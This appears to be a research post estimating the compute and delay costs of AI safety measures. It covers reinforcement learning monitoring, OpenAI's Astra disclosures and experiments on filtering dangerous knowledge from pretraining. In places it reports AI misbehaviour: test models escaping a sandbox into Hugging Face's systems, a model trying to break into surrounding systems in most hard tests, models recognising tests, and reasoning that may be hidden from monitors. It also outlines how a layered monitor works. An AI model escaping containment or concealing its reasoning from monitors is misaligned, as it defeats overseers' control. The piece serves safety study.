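The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training understate the compute behind its abilities. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on answers from a model in its R1 series, and V3's total leaves out the hours used to train that model. DeepSeek published R1's compute figures later, in the version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, took 101,000 GPU hours. Creating fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total of 147,000 is 5.5% of the GPU hours DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3, the base model for R1.

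The share of compute used for training after pretraining has kept rising. OpenAI's fine-tuning of InstructGPT in 2022 took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a budget for training after pretraining that exceeds 10% of the pretraining cost. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart on which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. A chart at a product launch is weaker evidence than a table of GPU hours, and xAI may be an outlier, but the chart fits the same trend.

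Reusing a base model raises the later stages' share of compute further, because the developer runs pretraining once but repeats the later stages for each version. The extra reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1, for example, took about 113,000 GPU hours on 224 GPUs and involved no new pretraining.

FLOP counts also understate the increase, because generating answers took eight times as long as training on them in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. If both steps ran on the same number of chips, and the training step was as efficient as pretraining, each FLOP of reinforcement learning took nearly seven times as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run with a tenth of pretraining's FLOPs would need about two-thirds of pretraining's GPU hours.

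This weakens but doesn't overturn the claim that late-stage safety measures use little compute. If safety problems make up 1% of a model's reinforcement learning, they would use at most 0.002% of total training compute with V3's figures. They would use 0.09% if reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and 0.5% if it uses the same amount. The last figure is nearly 300 times the first but is still small.

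Mistakes after pretraining now waste more compute as well. The one-in-twenty chance of having to repeat everything after pretraining added about 0.2% to the expected compute with V3's proportions, but it adds 2.5% when pretraining and the later stages use equal amounts. A developer in that position has less reason to try things out in the later stages.

Supervised fine-tuning has changed far less. A billion tokens of example answers, enough for a large number of refusals, would take 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain Olmo. The old claim still holds for measures that teach by example, but it holds less well for those that require the model to write long answers, run tools or work through a simulated task before anyone can judge whether it behaved safely.

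Longer reinforcement learning gives safety measures more answers to reuse. The run already generates these answers, so a second model can score them for safety as well as correctness. A judge with 3 billion active parameters needs 6 billion FLOPs to read a token, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model needs 256 billion to write that token and train on it. Scoring every answer would therefore add 2.3% to the run's compute. Generating a separate set of answers for safety would take as much compute per token as the main run.

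### From one model to a company's bill

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer.

The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification on Twitter that a forum user relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

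DeepSeek's figures give a rough cost for Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per GPU hour. At the same efficiency, 10²⁶ FLOPs would take 81 million GPU hours and cost about $160 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 an hour. Anthropic spent about sixty times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Ten such models would cost $1.6 billion, under 9% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year. The real price per operation could easily be higher, given how inefficiently reinforcement learning uses chips and what Anthropic pays for short-term capacity. But even at five times the price, the ten models would account for less than half of that spending. Unless the few larger models were far larger, most of the compute probably went to serving and experiments,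 as most of OpenAI's did in 2024.

It therefore matters a great deal which compute total a percentage is taken from. One percent of the training compute for one of these models is at most about $1.6 million at DeepSeek's price, while 1% of all Anthropic's compute for a quarter is $99 million. A company could add several percent to the cost of a final training run without much effect on its accounts, but the experiments to test whether the addition works might well cost more than the addition itself.

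### What the accounts leave out

DeepSeek's total for V3, $5.576 million at its assumed rental price, covers only the official training run. It excludes failed attempts and, as DeepSeek states, earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an earlier Allen Institute study by Morrison, Na and colleagues, is unusual in measuring such work. For a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters, development had about 50% of the environmental impact of the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments and other research used more compute than its final runs, which implies a much higher ratio.

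Chip hours also exclude salaries, office costs and payments for data. Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, so about $7.6 billion went to things other than compute and infrastructure. Nolan reports that $2 billion of this was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The remaining $5.6 billion or so includes the staff time that safety work needs, so a measure that adds 0.1% to training compute may add much more than 0.1% to the cost of the project.

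Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That percentage covers only research and development, so if research and development took half of the company's compute that week, safety work took 3% of the total.

The 6% figure also isn't the safety tax on any particular model. It could include research that never reaches a product, while the classifiers that screen customers' conversations would presumably count as serving. A single week can also be atypical, for example if a large training run is under way. Compute is also hard to divide when a safety measure shares a run with ordinary training. If a classifier scores documents for quality and danger in one pass, it would be reasonable to count all of the pass as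 safety work, or half of it, or only the few added tokens. Such a figure may therefore be least accurate for the safety measures that add the least compute.

Anthropic published the estimate for a different purpose. It wants to help outsiders follow the pace of AI development, and it regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to verify, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and check these figures. Its prospectus, by contrast, is written for investors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

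*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that every large developer regularly disclose how much compute it devotes to each use and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Its sample disclosure has separate entries for serving customers, safeguard classifiers, research that makes models more capable, other research (including safety) and idle chips. The percentages in the sample are illustrative. Real ones would show how much compute developers use for monitoring as a share of serving, which is the relevant comparison for a measure that runs whenever a model is used. They would show less about training, because the sample groups pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments under research. To estimate how much compute a safety measure adds at one of those stages, an outsider would still need a breakdown by stage, like the one DeepSeek gave for V3.

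## What developers disclose about safety work before release

Developers also publish accounts of their safety measures, many of them in system cards. A system card is a document released with a model that describes its training and the tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its publications on the model cover every stage from the pretraining data to use by customers, and one of them gives a figure for the cost of monitoring.

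Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its safety measures are therefore probably more extensive than a typical model's.

### Filters on pretraining data

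The clearest example of a shared filter comes from an earlier release, gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models from August 2025 whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the models' pretraining text. According to the model card, it reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper, adds that OpenAI also about halved how often several biology datasets appeared in the training mix.

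Reusing the filters saved mostly human work. OpenAI had already defined what counted as dangerous, and it didn't have to repeat the whole of that work for gpt-oss. A filter still has to read each new body of text, however. If a classifier with *n* parameters reads *P* tokens, and a model with *N* active parameters then trains on *D* tokens, the reading adds this fraction to training compute:

$$\frac{2nP}{6ND} = \frac{nP}{3ND}$$

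A classifier with 100 million parameters that reads twice as much text as the model trains on would add 1.3% to the training compute of a model with 5 billion active parameters, but under 0.1% for one with 100 billion. Training several models on the same filtered text, as OpenAI did with the two gpt-oss models, divides the filtering compute among them.

Using the biology datasets half as often takes even less work, because it only requires changing a few numbers in the training mix. The main drawback is that the model may become less capable in biology. The benefit is uncertain, because the model still trains on much of the material.

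A filter built for an older model may also work poorly on a new model's training data. The gpt-oss corpus concentrated on science, mathematics and code, so a filter designed for a different mix of text could remove more harmless scientific material from it. OpenAI didn't report how much text the filters removed or how accurate they were, so it's hard to judge how much useful text was lost or how much safety improved.

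For GPT-5, OpenAI used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that labels harmful text, to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data. The Moderation API was already a product, so this is another case of reuse. The shorter description of training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering to reduce personal information but no filter for weapons knowledge. The card also attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to the composition of its pretraining data, but doesn't describe what changed. OpenAI may well have filtered dangerous material from Astra's training data too, but the card neither confirms nor rules this out.

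### Safety training that reuses an attacker

OpenAI trains its models to resist attacks (adversarial training) using GPT-Red, an automated system that writes the attacks. It also uses GPT-Red to test the models after training, so the cost of building the system is shared between two stages and several models.

Using the same attacker for training and testing can make a test less informative, since the model may learn that attacker's habits without becoming harder to attack in general. OpenAI therefore used an attacker that had not produced any training data to generate half the prompts in its main tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Keeping a second attacker for testing gives up some of the saving but makes the result more trustworthy.

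OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide malicious instructions in a document or web page the model reads. The earlier figure was 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The training seems to have caused few needless refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests. But OpenAI expected the safeguards around the model to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Tests of the model alone do not measure this disruption.

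### Monitoring reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning with tools, a model may run code, use a network or look for unintended ways to earn a reward. Such behavior led to a serious incident for OpenAI in July 2026, when models being tested for offensive cyber skills got out of their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

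OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, extended the company's monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, states that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. The August rule covered less capable models, but only when they used tools.

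The monitor uses probes to read the model's activations at every token it writes. When the probes detect a possible problem, a second model reviews what happened. More serious cases go to AI agents that investigate further, and then to people. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

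Much of the data needed to monitor a training run already exists, because the run computes the model's activations and produces a transcript of its actions, tool use and written reasoning. Monitoring also requires small calculations for the probes, a second model to read the transcript, investigations and staff on call. False alarms can delay training. One needless two-hour pause a week would take up 1.2% of a run's time.

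OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, and notes that it varies substantially between workloads. Inference, which means running the model to produce text, is only part of reinforcement learning. By the rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2*N* FLOPs and training on it takes 6*N*, so a monitor that uses 20% of the inference compute adds 0.4*N* to a total of 8*N*, or 5% of the run's compute.

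The share of chip time could be much larger. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure of compute its 20% refers to. If it means chip time, and writing takes eight times as long as training, as it did for Olmo 3, monitoring adds about 18% to the chip time of a run.

The effect on the whole cost of training depends on how much of it is reinforcement learning:

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, in FLOPs | What monitoring adds to the total FLOPs of both |
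|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 0.5% |
| Equal | 2.5% |

These estimates assume that the model trains on every answer it generates. If a developer discards many of the answers, generating them takes up a larger share of the run, so monitoring adds more to the total.

A 20% overhead is high for a measure that reuses so much. The same compute could run a model a fifth the size of the monitored one over every full transcript once. Because the probes escalate only some cases, the later layers can use larger models or spend much longer on each suspicious case. OpenAI could presumably reduce the overhead by escalating fewer cases, at the risk of missing some.

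Monitoring a training run takes more compute with every token generated, but it is done only once per model because the run eventually ends. After release, the same monitor needs compute every time someone uses the model. If a model pretrains on 15 trillion tokens, monitoring 2.25 trillion tokens generated during its reinforcement learning takes as many FLOPs as extending pretraining by 1%.

The reused material may also become less informative. Part of the monitor's evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two indirect measures of how useful that reasoning is to a monitor: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes raised the first,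 while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could raise the second. OpenAI concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor this way, and it already considers Astra harder to monitor than Sol. A developer may therefore have to spend more on other evidence, such as activations and records of actions, to get the same protection.

Developers also face a limit on reusing the monitor's output. A second model has already judged the transcripts, so turning its verdicts into rewards would take little extra work. But a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the revealing parts, which would make the monitor less useful. Developers who keep some of the monitor's judgments out of training give up training signal, and compute figures don't include that loss.

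### When the tests take place

Some of Astra's tests took place well before its release. Before employees can use a model of this kind, OpenAI now requires it to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether it stays within its instructions and authority. OpenAI restricts access at first and widens it later. The tests have to come this early because a capable model can do damage inside the company too, but they delay the company's own researchers from using it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, so each week without a better one slows other projects.

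In another case, OpenAI paused internal access to an unreleased model after it behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. An OpenAI employee quoted on the blog thezvi said the pause sacrificed "internal acceleration".

Before public release, OpenAI ran its main content and jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that surround it in the product. These tests measure what the training achieved, which still matters if a classifier fails. Other tests included some of the surrounding safeguards, such as the protections for users under 18. Customers use the whole system, so both kinds of test are useful. Neither automatically covers a compressed copy of the model or a later update. OpenAI cautions that the scores for older models in its new card may come from later versions than those it tested at launch.

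OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Reusing real tasks meant the company didn't have to invent scenarios, and real tasks probably resemble later use more closely than invented ones.

A test of this size can use little compute compared with training. If each task takes 50,000 tokens and the model has 100 billion active parameters, the simulation takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.0005% of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs. Judging the transcripts and repeating the test on several versions of the model add to this, but even a hundred times the compute would be only 0.05% of the training run.

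Building tests takes more human effort, and tests become less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that information about those flaws had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also retired two older sets of tests for hidden instructions because recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. So a developer can't count on reusing a test for many generations of models.

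Developers can use less compute to choose what to test. OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, a page on its alignment research blog, describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful conversations for a safety evaluation. The classifiers take little compute to run on a large collection, so developers can run the reasoning models mainly on a smaller part of it.

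Results from worst-case tests can be easier to reuse for later models than results from tests of ordinary behaviour. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be harmful and then measured what it could do. OpenAI later fine-tuned the same models to classify text, producing gpt-oss-safeguard. It decided that the worst-case results applied to the new models because the extra training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. This is a reasonable inference, since the researchers had already tested gpt-oss after much more harmful training. Results from a test of whether gpt-oss refuses dangerous requests would be harder to reuse, because even harmless fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

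Human-led testing is harder to share. For Astra, experts assessed whether the model could break into a well-protected browser and operating system. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. Much of the expense of such an audit is probably staff time, which doesn't get cheaper when chips do.

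### How much delay OpenAI reported

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to better isolate its research systems, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18 and restarted on August 28. On September 1, the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

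The delay to Astra itself is harder to work out, because OpenAI acknowledges that it delayed parts of the model's development and release but gives no total. On August 7, it determined that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it released the model 27 days later. That interval doesn't measure the time-to-deployment tax, because a new model would have needed some testing and preparation anyway.

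OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold, and it moved safety research to the new secure systems first. The two-week pause therefore didn't waste two weeks of compute; it mostly disrupted the order of research and slowed it down. The company writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Part of the pause came from adding protections late. OpenAI had to stop existing work, check each workload and move it to a more isolated system. Building the same isolation into a cluster before anyone used it would probably have caused less delay. If the new systems work, later models should be able to use them without another pause of the same length, much as later versions of InstructGPT benefited from the first one's data and code.

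*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need to slow down. The lack of a pause doesn't show whether Anthropic already had comparable protections, had models that posed different risks, or applied a different standard.

A developer can also release a model on time but restrict its most dangerous abilities. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their most cyber-capable configurations to vetted users. This takes little compute compared with monitoring every token, but the developer needs staff to vet users and loses sales to customers who would have paid for full access. Because OpenAI planned to widen access gradually, part of the loss is that some defenders have to wait to use the model to find and fix flaws.

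OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement could affect release dates. Monitoring records and test results could supply much of the evidence at little extra cost, but someone would still have to assemble the evidence into an argument and check it. If the run had to wait for that, the developer would need to find other work for the chips reserved for it.

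### What can be inferred from a disclosed cost

The table lists the main measures in OpenAI's accounts, together with Anthropic's estimate for all its safety work in one week of July 2026.

| Developer | Stage | Measure | Disclosed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pretraining, gpt-oss | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Pretraining, GPT-5 | Classifiers for harmful content | Not disclosed |
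| OpenAI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Astra | Training against automated attacks | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and evaluations | Layered monitoring | About 20% of the inference compute monitored |
| OpenAI | Research systems | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI | Before internal use, Astra | Required alignment evaluations | Not disclosed |
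| OpenAI | Before release, Astra | Stronger safeguards and tests of them | Some delay, length not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Deployment, Astra | Monitoring of all use with tools | "Significant compute cost", no figure |
| Anthropic | Research and development | All safety work | About 6% of research and development compute |

OpenAI can evidently bear the 20% overhead of its monitoring, and Constantin reports that the company will not bill customers for it. In remarks quoted by thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman described shifting "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. What OpenAI gives up depends on how it would otherwise have used that compute. A smaller developer that is short of chips might have to cancel a training run to free up compute for the same monitor.

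The 20% figure covers the whole system, so it also doesn't show what expanding any one part would cost. Suppose the probes account for 1 percentage point and the reviews and investigations for 19. Adding another probe would then cost very little, while sending twice as many cases for review could nearly double the total. Some of the monitoring may also have been worth doing for commercial reasons, since a model that cheats to earn rewards is often a worse product. If so, only part of the 20% should count as a cost of safety. The figure also leaves out engineers, on-call staff and interrupted runs, which would raise it.

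Disclosures are even less informative about how well a measure works. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible security tasks and watched whether they tried to break into the surrounding systems. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But between the two models, OpenAI had changed the pretraining data, the grading during reinforcement learning and the training against attacks, and Astra was also more capable. OpenAI warns in Astra's card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can recognize that they are being tested. Even if the improvement is real, the two scores don't show which change produced it, or whether the cheapest one would have been enough. Finding out would require comparing models trained in the same way except for a single measure.

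## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge during pretraining

A filter for dangerous knowledge could share the work of filtering a corpus for quality, and FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, gives an idea of what that work costs. Its developers had a large model score 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the scores and ran it over 15 trillion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), running the classifier took 6,000 H100 GPU hours, or $12,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek used about 440 times as many GPU hours to pretrain V3 on a similar amount of text.

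The classifier removed about 92% of the text. Developers still train on the remainder, FineWeb-Edu. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained partly on it. The value of adding a danger score to such a pass depends on how well filtering works, which several teams have tested by training models with and without it.

### Filtering out dangerous biology

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The team trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. The models differed only in how the team filtered their text. When filtering removed text, the team repeated a little of what remained to reach the same total.

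The team used WMDP-Bio as a proxy for weapons knowledge. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses, and it comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. None of this material is especially dangerous, but a model that has learned it well has probably learned more about biological weapons too.

The filter had two steps. The first was a simple text search for 6,178 specialised terms, which a large model, Llama 3.3 70B, had extracted from the papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus, and these made up about 92% of the pretraining documents. The rest went to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining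 documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. With the classifier, the mid-training figure fell to 4.96%.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
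| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the proxy questions. When the model could see the answer options, the best filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. When the model had to rate each answer separately, filtering removed most or all of that advantage. Some of the remaining advantage in the easier format may come from skill at guessing, although the test already excluded 405 questions that other models could answer without reading them.

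O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, although the model trained with the strictest filter scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU. EleutherAI's article about the paper, *Deep Ignorance*, calls this a slight regression. They trained one model per setting, so differences of a point or two in either direction could be chance. The models were also fairly weak for their size, so the tests might have missed a loss that would show up in a stronger model.

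### What the filter cost

The paper's appendix lists the compute for the most expensive version, which used the classifier in both stages.

| Item | FLOPs | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.3 70B | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | Fixed |
| Synthetic documents for training the classifier | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | Fixed |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | Fixed |
| Filtering the pretraining corpus | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | Amount of text |
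| Filtering the mid-training corpus | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | Amount of text |

The items add up to about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, so the filter added 0.83% to the training compute. If the keyword search alone filters the pretraining corpus, the fourth item is unnecessary and the filter adds only 0.61%.

These percentages would rise slightly, to 1.2% and 0.8%, with the usual count of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token for training. The team counted 8.32, mainly because it recomputed some activations to save memory.

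None of the items grows with the size of the model being trained, so the filter would add 0.08% for a model ten times as large trained on the same text, and 0.03% if there were also ten times as much text. This assumes that a larger model doesn't need a more accurate filter, which may be wrong if larger models learn more from the few documents the filter misses.

About 70% of the compute went into building the classifier. Running the danger filter in the same pass as quality filtering would therefore save at most 30% of the compute for a first filter. It would save a larger share on later models, because the classifier would already exist. In this experiment the team ran the danger filter separately, on text that others had already filtered for quality.

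Filtering added proportionally more GPU time than FLOPs. The filtering run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 GPU hours it took to train a model. At the speed the team achieved in training, the classifier's arithmetic would have taken under 40 GPU hours, so the chips were probably idle for most of the run while the keyword search ran or data loaded. At the speed of the FineWeb-Edu pass, processing 550 billion tokens would take about 220 GPU hours, or 1.4% of training time. A developer would therefore need to engineer the filtering run well to keep the added GPU time as low as the FLOP count suggests.

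The human work of making examples was already done. The WMDP datasets, which also cover cybersecurity, cost over $200,000 to make. EleutherAI's compute contract for all the pretraining runs in the project came to $476,000. For a danger without existing examples, making them could easily cost more than the filtering.

### Attempts to undo the filter

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models regained some of the missing knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model. The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when a harmful subject comes up. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on ordinary questions, but a small amount of fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid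 it, while the filtered models learned no dangerous biology from the same articles.

Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but close to the unfiltered model when given them. This matters for any model that can search the web. Circuit breaking did help in this test, so combining it with filtering covers more cases, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

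Filtering also seems better at limiting what a model knows than at shaping how it behaves. In earlier experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, while a tendency such as rudeness can arise from almost any text.

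The team also tried mixing false biology documents into the mid-training data. These did little to slow an attacker and often raised the models' scores on the proxy questions.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic in 2025, using a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford cite this experiment and Deep Ignorance as evidence that removing documents is effective, but argue that a document is too large a unit to filter by. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their document classifier marked 18% of FineWeb-Edu as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. More than three-quarters of all documents contained at least one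 medical token.

Rathi and Radford therefore classified every token. In one version of their method, medical tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. On two medical exams, the models trained on token-filtered text scored around chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects were unaffected. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, which is encouraging for developers who train much larger models.

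Token filtering didn't make refusals harder to teach. When the models were trained to refuse health questions, the one with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused health questions and ordinary requests at similar rates.

Restoring the largest models' medical knowledge by fine-tuning on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, a standard unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Document filtering had a much larger advantage in Deep Ignorance, where it outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The two studies used different comparison methods, subjects and model sizes, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a large commercial model.

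The paper describes the added compute only as a small fraction of pretraining. The classifier combines one model that reads forwards with another that reads backwards. If each has 224 million parameters, I roughly estimate that running both over every training token once adds 8% to the compute for pretraining the 1.8-billion-parameter model, and 0.15% for a model with 100 billion. Training the classifier's two models takes additional compute, but this needs to be done only once.

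These experiments also suggest a limit to scoring quality and danger in a single classifier pass. Rathi and Radford built a small classifier for filtering that was more accurate than a larger general-purpose one, and they found that even a modest rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Taking the danger score from a quality classifier might save some compute, but the loss of accuracy could outweigh the saving. Since the compute for filtering is a small part of a large model's budget, a separate classifier may well be the better choice.

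### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach trains on the dangerous text but tries to store what the model learns from it in a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete after training by setting them to zero. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled dangerous, only the reserved parameters are updated. For some of the text labelled safe, the reserved parameters are switched off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model as usual.

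The main advantage is that the method tolerates missed labels. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates them too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as capable in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under 1 million tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens.

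The team then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, this model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU.

The method made training on general knowledge 5–6% less efficient, depending on the estimate. This is several times the relative overhead of the filter in Deep Ignorance, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to shrink as models grow, as there is with a filter's overhead. In the same experiment, filtering slightly improved general knowledge, because compute that would have gone to biology went to other subjects.

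*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a version for companies that want to sell several models with different knowledge. It adds a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but trains the shared parameters only half the time. When serving the model, the company switches on only the modules a customer may use.

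One training run produced five versions of an 800-million-parameter model: one with none of the four extra subjects and four with one subject each. These performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered text, and together took a fifth of the compute. The method saves compute only if a company wants several versions, because a company that needs only the safest one could filter the text and train once.

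Modules again kept out more of the forbidden knowledge than filtering did when labels were missing. With only half the text labelled, filtered models did as well on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while models trained with modules did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Each active module also adds up to 10% to the parameters in one type of layer, which makes the model slightly larger, so each use costs slightly more for customers with access to a subject.

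Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the separation persisted or improved with size. But their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than Deep Ignorance used. They also don't know whether later instruction training or reinforcement learning would weaken the separation, and they expect the added complexity to discourage developers.

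### Viral proteins and an $80 attack

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging about tamper resistance. It covers models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how proteins behave, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release them with open weights, so safeguards outside the model offer little protection.

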